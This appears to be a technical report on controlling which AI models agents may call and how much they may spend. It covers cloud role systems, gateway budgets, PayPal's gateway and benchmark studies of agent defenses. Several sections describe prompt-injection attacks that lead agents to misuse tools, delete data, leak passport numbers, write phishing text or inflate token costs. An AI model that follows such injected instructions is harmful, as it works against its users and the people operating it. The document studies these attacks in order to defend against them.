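Suppose an attacker hijacks the support agent and uses it to write phishing messages. If the small model costs as much as GPT-6 Luna, a message that uses 500 input and 500 output tokens costs about $0.0003, so the agent's $10 pays for more than 30,000 messages. Every request comes from a verified caller, is for a permitted model and stays within the quota. Controls on the agent's tools might stop it from sending the messages, but not from returning them to the attacker in the chat.

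## Comparison with role-based access in cloud systems

Cloud providers used roles to control access to storage and databases long before they offered AI models, and they now use the same systems for models. Cloud roles are generally better than gateway grants at denying access, because an administrator can often write a rule that no later rule overrides. They are worse at limiting consumption, because the built-in model quotas apply to a whole account, project or subscription. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began to address this on December 1, 2026, when it announced a gateway with a budget for each user.

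### The formal role model

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, defined a model with four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. Two relations connect them:

- UA ⊆ U × R lists which users hold which roles.
- PA ⊆ P × R lists which permissions belong to which roles.

A user can hold many roles, and a permission can be assigned to many roles. Each session belongs to one user, who activates some of their roles. The session has every permission assigned to at least one of those active roles.

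Suppose a developer at the example company holds the roles "developer" and "security tester", and only the second grants access to GPT-6 Cyber. For ordinary programming, the developer can open a session with just the first role, so a bug in that session cannot trigger a call to GPT-6 Cyber. This protects less well against an attacker, because the role-based model lets users change their active roles at any time. A program that controls the session could activate the second role unless the system requires a fresh login.

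Roles can also form a hierarchy, where a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. If "large-model user" is senior to "small-model user", a developer with the senior role can open a session with only the junior role active and run an agent in that session. This restricts the agent's permissions, much as a caveat restricts what a macaroon permits, provided the agent cannot change the session's roles.

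Constraints limit these arrangements. For example, a company can make two roles mutually exclusive, so that the person who approves access to GPT-6 Cyber cannot also use it. Permissions in the role-based model only grant access, as in Aperture, and Sandhu and colleagues treat any denial as a constraint. They mostly discuss human users but note that a user could also be an autonomous agent, such as a robot.

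*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) turned this work into a draft standard. Every compliant system must let an administrator look up a user's roles and a role's users. Support for looking up a role's permissions is optional because many well-accepted products lacked it. According to NIST, the American National Standards Institute adopted the standard in 2004, and a revision followed in 2012.

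Sandhu and colleagues suggest that a role differs from a group of users in that its members and its permissions should be about equally easy to find. Unix groups fail this test because finding a group's permissions generally means searching every file. Aperture's groups come closer but do not quite pass. One list shows who is in the "developers" group, but to find out which models they can use, an administrator has to read every grant in both places where grants can be stored.

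### Why a role does not limit consumption

In role-based access control, a request succeeds if the session has the required permission. Using a permission does not remove it, so the ten-thousandth request gets the same answer as the first. A quota needs a count that changes with each request, and role-based access control does not include one.

The constraints that Sandhu and colleagues describe can cap how many members a role has, how many roles a user has, or how many sessions have a permission at once. The cap on sessions comes closest to a quota. If only five sessions at a time can use the large model, fewer requests are likely to run at once, but there is still no limit on how many requests each session can send over a month.

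These caps also depend on each person having only one user identifier. Someone with two identifiers gets two allowances, just as a developer with two laptops gets two budgets under a per-device quota in Aperture.

### Attribute-based control and role explosion

The *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) describes role-based control as a special case of attribute-based control in which the deciding attribute is the role. It warns that decisions based on several factors can require many narrow roles, a problem known as role explosion.

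Suppose the example company's 40 developers form four teams. Each team has separate cloud projects for development, testing and production, and the company decides separately who may use each of its two models in each project. With one role for every combination, it needs

4 teams × 3 environments × 2 models = 24 roles.

A third model raises the total to 36 roles. If the company also wants different rules for working hours and nights, it needs 72. It could use fewer by bundling permissions that always go together, but each exception would then need another role.

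Nine roles (four for teams, three for environments and two for models) are not enough, because permissions from different roles add up. A developer with the roles "payments team", "production" and "large model" gets every permission in each, and basic role-based access cannot express a permission that requires all three roles at once.

With an attribute rule, the company could allow a request if the caller's team matches the project's team and the model is on the list for the project's environment. A fifth team would need labels on its members and projects but no new rule. However, the company has to control these labels, unlike the ones in Cloudflare's earlier spending limits.

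Using attributes can also make the number of roles or rules grow exponentially. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) point out in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that n yes-or-no attributes have 2ⁿ combinations, so the worst case requires 2ⁿ roles or 2ⁿ rules. Ten attributes could require 1,024 roles or 1,024 rules. If four of the attributes rarely change, such as a person's position, and six change often, such as the time of day, a company can use roles for the four and rules for the six, which requires at most 16 roles and 64 rules.

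The two systems also differ in how easy they are to review. Designing roles can take many months, but afterwards it is easy to see who has which permissions. Attribute rules are quick to write, but to find out what one employee can do, an administrator may have to run a large set of rules in the same order as the system. Kuhn and colleagues describe a compromise in which attribute rules can only remove permissions that a role provides, so the roles show the most permissions each person could have.

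An attribute-based system can enforce a quota if the remaining budget is one of the attributes, with a rule such as "allow if the balance is above zero". The system would need a fresh balance for every request, because a stored one would let callers keep spending after the money ran out.

### AWS: permissions on named models

On Amazon Bedrock, an administrator can allow or deny particular actions on particular models. This statement, attached to the support agent's role, blocks every model except the small one:

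```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock:InvokeModel*",
    "bedrock:CreateModelInvocationJob"
  ],
  "NotResource": "arn:aws:bedrock:*::foundation-model/vendor.small"
}
```

This statement only denies, so the agent also needs a separate one that allows the small model. In AWS, a deny overrides any allow, so the support agent could not use the large model even if somebody had left a trial policy in place that allowed every model, as in the Aperture example.

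An administrator can set limits for a whole organization with service control policies (SCPs), which apply to every identity in the accounts they cover. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* gives an example that blocks all models except Amazon's and Anthropic's. Another example, in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock*, blocks DeepSeek's models everywhere. These policies never grant access, so a team inside the organization can narrow the permitted list but not widen it.

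A service control policy does not cover a caller whose identity belongs to an outside account. AWS says that only the policy on the company's private network endpoint applies to that caller, and that it works only if the traffic has to pass through that endpoint.

An incomplete list of blocked actions can leave another gap. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* blocks three actions, including the one that starts a batch job, which sends many prompts to a model at once. The organization-wide examples in the least-privilege guide block only the two actions for direct requests. A company that copied those examples could presumably leave batch jobs open to anyone with permission to start them.

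### AWS: quotas on accounts

Bedrock's standard quotas apply to an entire account rather than to individual callers. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* lists limits on tokens per minute, tokens per day and, for some models, requests per minute. Each limit covers the account's total use of one model in one region. The documentation for AWS's European cloud adds a daily cap on the account's use of all models combined. As with OpenAI's and Anthropic's rate limits, one agent that makes too many requests can use up the shared quota and delay all other callers.

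These quotas also do little to control spending. By default, the daily quota is the per-minute quota times the 1,440 minutes in a day, so a caller can use the full per-minute quota all day. An account with a quota of 200,000 tokens per minute could process 288 million tokens a day. On a model priced at $4 per million input tokens, that would cost $1,152 even if all the tokens were input.

A company can give each of its agents separate quotas by putting each one in its own AWS account. This is practical for two agents but probably not for 40 developers. AWS may also give new accounts lower quotas.

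Other AWS features report on usage without capping it. Since March 2026, Bedrock has published a minute-by-minute estimate of each account's quota consumption, and administrators can set alarms on it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports observability of First Token Latency and Quota Consumption* (2026). A company can also make its programs call models through tagged profiles, so that the bill shows which team or project spent the money. Calls made directly to a model don't carry these tags, but AWS re:Post's *Enforce Amazon Bedrock Usage Through Tagged Application Inference Profiles Using SCPs* describes two organization-wide policies that block such calls.

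### Azure and Google

In Azure, an administrator assigns a role at a scope, which can be a group of subscriptions, one subscription, a group of resources or a single resource. The role applies to everything inside that scope.

As of 2025, a company using OpenAI's models in Azure created a resource and added deployments to it, each making one model available. A role on the resource covered all its deployments, so a company that wanted the support agent to use the small model but not the large one usually put the two models in separate resources. Azure Policy, a separate system, could restrict which models anyone deployed.

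Microsoft set token quotas by subscription, region and model, and the customer divided each quota among its deployments. The customer could use this to limit individual callers, roughly. If the example company gave the support agent a deployment in a resource that no other caller could use, the deployment's share of the quota limited only that agent. However, the limit was in tokens per minute, so it did not cap the monthly bill. The company would also have needed 40 more deployments to limit each of its developers in the same way.

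In Google's cloud, administrators usually grant access to models at the project level. An organization policy can also list the models that projects may use, which sets an outer limit as an AWS service control policy does. As of 2025, Google's fixed model quotas applied to a project, often within one region. For newer Gemini models, Google had replaced these quotas with a pool of capacity shared among customers, so each customer's throughput depended on demand from the others. Neither arrangement gave individual callers their own quotas.

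### Amazon's new gateway

Bedrock Gateway lets a company set a dollar budget for each user and group. It enforces the budget before a request reaches the model, according to *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能* (2026), the Chinese version of AWS's press release. *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能* (何, 2026) reports that administrators can also choose which models each user or department may use.

何 writes that blocking calls at the limit eliminates the risk of overspending. This is true only if the gateway reserves each request's maximum cost in advance.

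AWS also previewed separate identities for agents and rule checks on what agents do, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Customers of AWS and Azure can now get a gateway with quotas from their own cloud provider, and Azure's can limit tokens. But both companies put these limits in the gateway, not in their role systems. A program with permission to call a model directly may therefore avoid the limit, as Rios found with Microsoft's gateway. A company should test a direct call before relying on a Bedrock Gateway budget.

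### The two approaches side by side

| | Cloud roles | Gateway grants |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of permission | An action on a resource, such as running a named model | Use of a model or route by a named caller or key |
| Deny rules | AWS has explicit denies that override every allow | DataRobot has them, Aperture does not |
| Metering | By account, project or subscription, usually also by model and region | By user, device, group or key, often in dollars |
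| Speed of change | Quick for adding people, slower for redesigning roles | Quick for new models, especially with wildcards |
| Delegation to agents | An agent gets its own role or borrows its user's | An agent gets its own key or tag, borrows its user's identity, or presents a credential that names both |
| Audit | Records calls by cloud identity, with costs by account or tag | Records the model, tokens and estimated cost for each caller |

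Role-based access assumes that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organizations which found that this tends to be true. With AI models, the permissions may change faster than the staff. A role that names Claude Fable 5.1 needs an edit when the company moves to Fable 5.2, even if nobody has changed jobs. A wildcard avoids the edit but may grant access to models that nobody has reviewed.

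Audit records can also differ in how much detail they contain. Microsoft says the Databricks gateway on Azure can store prompts and answers along with usage and cost. This helps an investigator find out what a hijacked agent sent to a provider, but it creates another store of sensitive data to protect.

### Where cloud roles are stronger

Cloud roles use role-based access control, which is much older and more widely used than access grants for AI models. Ferraiolo and Kuhn formalized it in 1992. By 2010, most users in organizations with at least 500 people were working under it, according to an analysis by the research institute RTI International that NIST cites. Administrators and auditors have had decades to learn how role systems fail, though any particular policy may still be unsafe.

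AWS also has better tools for checking policies. Its IAM Access Analyzer can translate a policy into logical formulas and test whether it allows any possible request that a reference policy forbids. A company could use this kind of check to confirm that a new policy does not give the support agent access to the large model. Sending a test request through a gateway, as Tailscale advises, only checks whether one caller can reach one model at that moment.

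Cloud policies can also protect files and databases, which model grants cannot. For example, one AWS role can let an agent call the small model and read one folder of training data, while denying it access to everything else.

However, a cloud's roles cover only what runs in that cloud, so they do not control a key that the company bought directly from OpenAI.

### Using roles and grants together

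A company can use cloud roles to set outer limits and a gateway to divide access among callers. Suppose the example company gets both its models from Bedrock. It could set up three layers:

1. An organization-wide policy denies model calls to every identity except the gateway's role.
2. The gateway's role allows the small and large models and no others.
3. The gateway's grants and quotas determine which of the 42 callers can use each model, and how much.

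The first layer stops identities inside the organization from bypassing the gateway. The second limits the harm from a careless grant. If someone grants access to every model and the company later adds a third model to the gateway's settings, AWS still refuses requests for that model until an administrator changes the gateway's role.

The second layer does not protect the large model from the support agent, because every request reaches AWS under the same gateway role. The company could add that protection by running a separate gateway for public-facing agents and denying that gateway's role access to the large model. A leftover grant on the second gateway then could not expose the model.

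This arrangement has drawbacks. AWS's own records list the gateway as the caller for every call made through it, so an investigator needs the gateway's log to find the original caller. All the callers also share the account's Bedrock quotas, so the gateway's own limits have to be low enough that one caller cannot use up those quotas. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets access to every model its role allows.

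### How many permissions people use

Hu and colleagues note that users accumulate permissions over time when administrators fail to revoke them from access lists. Several security vendors have tried to measure this accumulation in cloud systems.

In a 2022 report, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts at about 200 organizations and found that 99% of the identities had permissions they had not used in 60 days. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities used 1% of the permissions they had. Sysdig's 2023 report, based on data from customers of its cloud security software, found that 90% of granted permissions went unused. Its 2024 report put the figure at 98%.

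All three companies sold products for finding excess permissions, and organizations that use such products are not a random sample. The figures also measure different things, so a person with one unnecessary permission counts in full toward Unit 42's 99% but barely affects a percentage like Microsoft's. Sysdig's rise from 90% to 98% may reflect changes in its customer base or methods as well as in customers' habits.

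The very low usage rates partly reflect how clouds define permissions. A large cloud has thousands of actions, and a single wildcard can grant them all. An administrator who is granted 10,000 actions and regularly uses 100 of them uses 1% of the grant. The figures are good evidence that companies often grant far more than people need, but they do not measure how often an attacker benefits from the excess.

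### Grants that nobody prunes

A gateway has far fewer permissions to grant than a cloud system, so it could have a serious problem even if its usage rate were much higher than 1%. The example company has 42 callers and two models, so there are 84 possible caller-model pairs. It intends to grant each developer both models and each agent one, which covers 82 of those pairs.

Suppose the trial grant for everyone and every model is still in place when the company adds eight more models to try out. The gateway then allows all 420 pairs, up from 84 when there were only two models. If people keep working as before, they use 82 pairs, so the share in use falls from about 98% to about 20% without anyone writing a new grant.

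Most of the other 338 pairs may be harmless, such as a developer's access to another cheap model. But if the additions include GPT-6 Cyber, one of those pairs gives the support agent access to it. A company reviewing its grants should start with its most dangerous models and most exposed callers, even if they account for a tiny share of the excess.

The gateway's log records the caller and model for every request, which makes this review easier than in many systems. An administrator can list the caller-model pairs that have gone unused for 90 days and replace a wildcard with the names of the models people use. A 90-day window will miss some legitimate needs, such as an agent that runs only for the annual audit or a fallback model for outages, so the administrator should ask the owners of important programs before narrowing their grants.

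## Controlled experiments on limiting agents

The most direct experiment would run one agent on the same tasks and attacks several times, changing only its permitted models or its quota, and measure the damage. No published trial seems to have done this for model grants. For quotas, one group has replayed recorded attacks against spending caps, and Khan has compared ways of capping an agent stuck in a loop. Far more experiments restrict an agent's tools, but they offer only indirect evidence about model grants.

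### Restricting tools

Most of the tool experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software, a Slack chat, a bank and a travel service. The agent receives an ordinary task from a user, but some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo checks whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed.

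*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule can cover the details of a call as well as the tool, for example by letting the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program then checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that would do so need approval, and 6% of changes in the tests needed it.

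With GPT-4o running the agent, the rules reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed slightly fewer of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with the rules (76.3%) than without them (79.4%), according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Under attack, it completed more tasks with the rules (61.3% against 54.0%), presumably because fewer attacks distracted it.

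In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every proposed change automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that they considered unrealistic and corrected the scoring of a third by hand, so small differences from other groups' results mean little.

Stricter rules can prevent an agent from completing many more ordinary tasks while stopping few additional attacks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. The first restricts how information may flow through the agent, and the second checks where the data in each tool call came from. Under the first policy, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks. Under the second, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent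 completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. With a simple defense that repeats the user's request to the agent, 14.1% of attacks succeeded.

Two experiments test enforcement more directly. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), an operating-system kernel gave an agent running GPT-4o-mini only the functions each task needed. Under attack, the model tried 2,095 calls to functions it had not been given, and the kernel refused all of them. That count does not cover attacks that use a permitted function, such as tricking an agent whose task includes making payments into paying the wrong person.

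*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests the restrictions without relying on the attack to fool the model. The researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. In 609 cases, 18 attacks (3%) succeeded despite the restrictions. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, but this result should depend much less on the model than the GPT-4o results do.

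*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) compares detailed rules with the role-based control described in the previous section. On ten synthetic sets of requests, the rules scored 6.2 percentage points higher on average, and adding cryptographic proof of identity gained a further 0.8 points. The rules wrongly refused about 4.3% of legitimate requests. In a replay of AgentDojo's attacks, the system blocked 523 of the 588 it could judge, or 88.9%. It allowed every necessary call in 91 of 97 ordinary tasks, though no live agent tried to complete them.

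### What the attack scores miss

The AgentDojo benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful because the agent attempted a forbidden call, even if the defense blocked it. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, counts blocked attempts and executed calls separately. With a Llama model on the Slack tasks, the checks lowered the benchmark's attack success rate from 59.0% to 10.5%, but no malicious call that changed anything had run, so the true rate was zero. Across all four task sets, only two of the attacks counted against the protected Llama agent had run, both on travel tasks. In one, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy did not forbid.

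The benchmark also missed some harm. In the banking tasks, attackers could not send money to themselves, but some injected payments went to people the user had paid before. In nine of the office cases, the Llama agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. So a success rate near zero means only that few of the benchmark's own attacks worked, and other damage may still have occurred.

### AC4A

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data instead of tools. A user can let an agent read the calendar for June 2026, and the same permission applies whether the agent calls the calendar's programming interface or opens its web page. On a web page, the system covers the parts the agent may not see.

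A demonstration of the design used GPT-5.4-mini on a small game and a flight booking. The agent could read the calendar for June but not July, and it needed separate permission from the user to add an event. It could search for flights, but booking one and reading the user's credit card each needed a further permission. The demonstration did not measure how often attacks succeeded or how much useful work was lost, so it shows that the design can work but not how much harm it prevents.

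Sharma and Grossman consider upkeep the main practical limitation. Somebody has to specify which data each call or page element exposes, and a mistake can block legitimate work or reveal too much. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, and an administrator cannot easily write a rule such as "purchases under $200".

### What carries over to model access

The tool experiments support one feature of model gateways, their use of a check outside the model. The seL4 kernel blocked forbidden calls without relying on the model to comply, and a gateway can block requests for forbidden models in the same way.

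The reductions in harm do not carry over to model grants, because a model grant does not restrict tools. AgentDojo's attackers mostly want the agent to misuse a tool, for example by sending money or deleting files. A model grant alone would probably not have stopped most of the 39.9% of attacks that succeeded.

Model grants are also much coarser than Progent's rules. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler system that removes whole tools the task does not seem to need. The simpler system stopped fewer attacks and prevented more useful work, because it allowed either every use of a tool or none. A model grant has the same weakness, since it allows or refuses a model regardless of what the prompt contains.

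A grant can affect tool misuse indirectly, because it determines which model reads the attacker's text. In the same experiments, the attack success rate varied greatly between models even without any restrictions:

| Model running the agent | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Capability is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) measured how often attackers could make agents misuse their privileges. Averaged over four models, the attacks worked 90.55% of the time on agents that decide one step at a time and 79.05% on agents that plan first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they followed complex instructions better, though Claude Sonnet 4's low rate in the table is a counterexample.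 All these models are now old, so the example company should test its own two models with the support agent's tools before assuming the small one is safer.

### Attacks that inflate consumption

Hostile content can also make an agent use far more tokens than its task needs. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this kind on six models and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers who reported token use up to 142 times the normal amount, and 6 to 7 times in a more realistic deployment. The 658 and 142 figures are maximums, and the experiments measured different things, so the results do not show what a typical attack would cost.

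Zhang and colleagues also report that, in their own tests, the 69 attack sessions with known prices cost $0.82 on average, about 59 times the $0.014 average for nine ordinary sessions. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40. The ratio is a rough estimate because there were only nine ordinary sessions and the tests used a mix of models.

Costs can rise this fast because an agent usually sends the whole conversation again with each request. Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and each tool reply adds T tokens. Over N requests, the provider bills for

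N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

input tokens, leaving out the model's own text. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten requests use 65,000 input tokens and twenty use 230,000. Twice as many requests therefore cost about three and a half times as much, although caching reduces the price of the repeated text.

Much of the cost of an attack seems to come from the length of the session. When Zhang and colleagues compared four-step attacks with ordinary sessions that were also four steps long, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, and one kind hardly raised it. Limiting the number of requests in a session can therefore prevent much of the expense.

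### How long the support agent's budget would last

Suppose the example company's support agent handles 700 conversations a day at $0.014 each, or $9.80 a day. Its bucket holds $10 and refills at $10 a day. An attacker then takes over an outside service that the agent calls in every conversation, and the average cost rises to $0.82 per conversation.

The agent now spends about $24 an hour and empties the bucket in about 25 minutes, after a dozen conversations. Without a quota, the company would lose $574 in a day. With the quota, it spends about $20 in the first 24 hours, plus the cost of any requests in flight when the money runs out. But $20 pays for only about 24 of the day's 700 conversations, so most customers get no answer.

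A second cap on each conversation helps if the attack affects only some of them. If it affected one in ten, the day's conversations would cost about $66, and the bucket would last a little over four hours. If the gateway stopped each conversation at $0.10, the total would fall to about $16, and the bucket would last more than a day and a half. Customers in the affected conversations might still get no answer, but the others would get one. To enforce this cap, the gateway has to identify which requests belong to the same conversation, and it cannot rely on a label that a hijacked agent could change.

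### Testing spending caps

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against session caps of $0.05, $0.10 and $0.50, each combined with limits on prompt size, prompt growth and the number of tool calls. Every combination stopped all 41 attacks. But the growth limit acted first in 40 of them, so the replay provides little evidence of what a dollar cap would do alone. Recorded attacks also cannot adapt to a defense. In a smaller live test, the controls stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

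These limits can also stop legitimate work. In one test, a cap of five consecutive steps with tools interrupted all 60 of the longer workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps each. Another test used only a dollar cap on 24 legitimate tasks. With a fixed cap of $0.10, the agent finished 13. The cap interrupted nine others, each after nine of its ten steps, so the user paid for almost the whole task and got no result.

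Under a second schedule, the cap could rise to $0.16 as the agent made verified progress, and the agent finished 22 of the 24 tasks. The higher cap may explain the whole improvement. A company setting a cap should therefore look at the cost of its longest legitimate tasks as well as the average.

Khan tested whether caps hold when an agent keeps retrying a failed step. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and had a budget of $0.02. LiteLLM's budget check and four other common controls let the agent overspend in all 30 runs. Three of the five count steps, not spending. LiteLLM's check counts dollars, but only after each request, so it let one request too many through, as the earlier formula predicts.

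Khan's program reserved the maximum cost of each request before sending it, and never exceeded the spending cap. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they count as little more than one observation, but the cap also held in 160 more varied runs. By default, the program reserved four to six times the actual cost. Its guarantee does not cover reasoning models, because providers can bill for hidden reasoning beyond the caller's output limit. A gateway that reserves money for such a model also needs the provider's own controls on reasoning.

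### Telling an agent its budget

A gateway could report the remaining balance to the agent, so that the agent can plan its work or stop early. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge how much a task will use. They recorded five models working on puzzles, searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. Then, at each step of each recording, they asked the same model how much more it would need or whether the task had become impossible.

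All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, on every kind of task. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 71.9% of the software problems, but the true remaining cost fell within its predicted range only 30.3% of the time. In runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

The predictions were still useful. Stopping whenever a model labeled its task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The study collected thousands of predictions for each model and task, but it used recordings of agents that had no cap, so it does not show how an agent behaves when its money is about to run out.

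In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that could see how many tool calls they had left chose different strategies and got better results with fewer resources. Without that information, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro used its whole allowance on direct searches and failed to find the answer. Agents may not manage budgets well in every decision, however. *AllocBench* (2026) found that leading models could divide a budget in an abstract exercise but not when they had to decide whether a reusable tool was worth building.

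These studies all involve agents trying to do their assigned task. A hijacked agent may ignore its budget or deliberately use it up, so showing an agent its budget can reduce waste but cannot replace a quota that the gateway enforces.

### The tests in "Delegation Without Trust"

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose broker for tool calls has come up in earlier sections, derive eight requirements for a system in which agents delegate work:

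- Every permission traces back to a person who granted it.
- Each delegation can only narrow a permission.
- A credential works only for the program that received it.
- Credentials expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- An administrator can revoke a permission promptly.
- A tamper-evident log records every privileged action.
- Something other than the model decides what to allow.

The list is useful for checking how a gateway handles identity and permissions. By default, three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) met none of the eight requirements, and the Model Context Protocol met some, most only partly. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent. For the others, they inspected the code or read the specification. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the main lesson for developers is that they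 have to add one.

The attack tests are weaker evidence. Dantuluri and Sundi built an unprotected system that passes one broad credential to every agent and lets the model decide what to allow. All four of their attacks succeeded against this system, and their broker blocked all four, but this difference is largely a result of how they designed the two systems. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged credentials, but random forgeries should almost never pass a working signature check, so this test can catch only gross programming errors. The tests did not use a live model. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, not counting the network delays in a service such as PayPal's, which the next section covers.

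The paper also presents LLM Shield, a commercial product from the authors' employer, VotalAI, as a production system built on the same principles. The experiments tested only the separate broker, so they are not evidence that the product works. The broker is about 160 lines of code that the authors have not released, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments with the same code.

None of the eight requirements concerns consumption, so a system could meet all of them and still let a hijacked agent spend without limit on a model it is allowed to use.

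## A large gateway in production: PayPal's report

PayPal sends most kinds of AI traffic through one gateway, Cosmos, which its engineers described in detail in October 2026. Sasidharan and colleagues report that, as of September, more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business projects used it to reach over 100 models. It handled millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day, and supported more than 2,000 simultaneous voice calls with customers.

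The engineers first tried an existing gateway. It could route requests, but at the time it could not handle live voice traffic, control access by identity, or enforce budgets for people and departments. They built their own on Envoy, an open-source proxy (a program that relays network traffic and can inspect it).

### Layers of access

PayPal's gateway decides who may use a model in several layers:

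| Layer | Who controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | Platform administrators | Lists the models the gateway offers |
| Model restriction | Platform administrators | Allows or denies the organization under a named leader, with exemptions for individuals |
| Business-unit list | Platform administrators | Opens a model to certain business units or closes it to them |
| Business-unit switch | The unit's own administrators | Turns a model off for that unit |
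| Limited access | Platform administrators | Reserves a model for a short list of named people, with its own spending limits and an expiry date |
| Pilot | Platform administrators | Sets access for groups of people in a trial with fixed dates |

At PayPal, each layer can generally only narrow the access that the layers above it allow, so a careless rule that opened a model to a whole business unit would not give access to anyone the model restriction denies. In Aperture, by contrast, one leftover grant for everyone opens every model to every caller.

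Pilots are the exception because their rules, once in force, override the other layers for the people enrolled. A pilot can therefore presumably give someone a model that another layer denies, so an administrator who wants to know who can use a dangerous model has to check the running pilots as well.

The gateway returns "not found" for both forbidden and nonexistent models, so a developer can't tell a missing permission from a misspelled model name. The developer may have to ask an operator, who can see the real reason in the gateway's logs.

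### Rules that follow the reporting chain

PayPal's model restrictions name leaders instead of teams. The gateway looks up the caller's full management chain in the company directory, and a rule applies to everyone whose chain includes the named leader.

Suppose a company allows a model only within its head of security's organization. A developer who transfers from security to marketing loses access without anyone editing a rule once the directory change reaches the gateway, which may take a while because the gateway caches directory lookups. When a whole team moves, its access and budgets move with it.

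Sasidharan and colleagues say that such rules survive reorganizations without edits, but this presumably holds only while the named leader stays in the job. If the head of security leaves, an allow rule naming that person matches nobody, and the security team will complain the same day. A deny rule naming a departed leader also matches nobody, but no one will complain, because the failure only lets people use a model they should not have.

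### Spending counters and budgets

Many systems keep one running total for each budget. PayPal's gateway instead keeps a separate counter for each person, model and period, where a period is a calendar day, week or month. A budget has no counter of its own. It has a cap and a tag, such as "large models" or the name of a vendor, and the gateway adds up the relevant counters whenever a request arrives:

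ρ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / θ

Here c₁ to cₙ are the person's spending in the current period on each of the n models with the tag, and θ is the cap. If ρ is 1 or more, the gateway blocks the person's requests for models with that tag.

Suppose the cap on large models is $200 a month, and a developer has spent $150 on one large model and $60 on another. Then ρ = 210/200 = 1.05, so the gateway refuses the developer's requests to every model tagged as large. The developer can still use the small ones.

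A new budget immediately counts money people have already spent. Say the same developer has spent $40 on small models by the 20th of the month, when an administrator introduces a $30 monthly cap on them. The gateway adds up counters that have been running since the 1st, divides the $40 total by the $30 cap to get 1.33, and refuses the next request for a small model. If each budget had its own counter, the new one would start at zero on the 20th, and the developer could spend another $30. Price changes don't alter past spending, because the gateway records each request in dollars at that day's price.

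In an emergency, this lets an administrator stop a runaway agent by adding a cap below what it has already spent. The gateway will block the agent as soon as the new rule reaches the servers. This also makes a badly chosen cap more disruptive, because the cap can block hundreds of people as soon as it takes effect.

A model added later falls under existing budgets without any change to the rules, as long as it has the right tags. If somebody forgets to tag a new large model as large, the cap on large models presumably won't apply to it.

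Like Aperture, the gateway charges for a request only after the answer has finished, so requests still in progress can push usage past a cap, though PayPal can also limit requests per minute. The gateway's quota periods are fixed windows, so someone can spend one full allowance just before a reset and another just after it.

The counters may also miss partial answers, because they depend on token counts that arrive at the end of an answer. If a program disconnects halfway through, the gateway still logs the request, but Sasidharan and colleagues do not say whether it charges the partial answer to the person's budget. If it doesn't, a program that always disconnects early could spend money without ever reaching its cap.

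### Blocks, pauses and exceptions

A budget can trigger a block, which lasts until the period ends, or a pause, which lasts a set number of hours. Each rule can trigger only one pause per period, so that a person who comes back later isn't penalized again. A pause gives people time to notice a runaway agent, but it doesn't cap the agent's spending. If nobody has fixed the agent when the pause ends, the agent can keep spending until it reaches a block.

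Business units can get exceptions. If the company approves a $400 cap on large models for one unit, the developer who has spent $210 can continue, while people in other units still stop at $200. Platform administrators can lock a maximum that no unit may exceed. With a lock at $300, the gateway would reject the request for a $400 cap.

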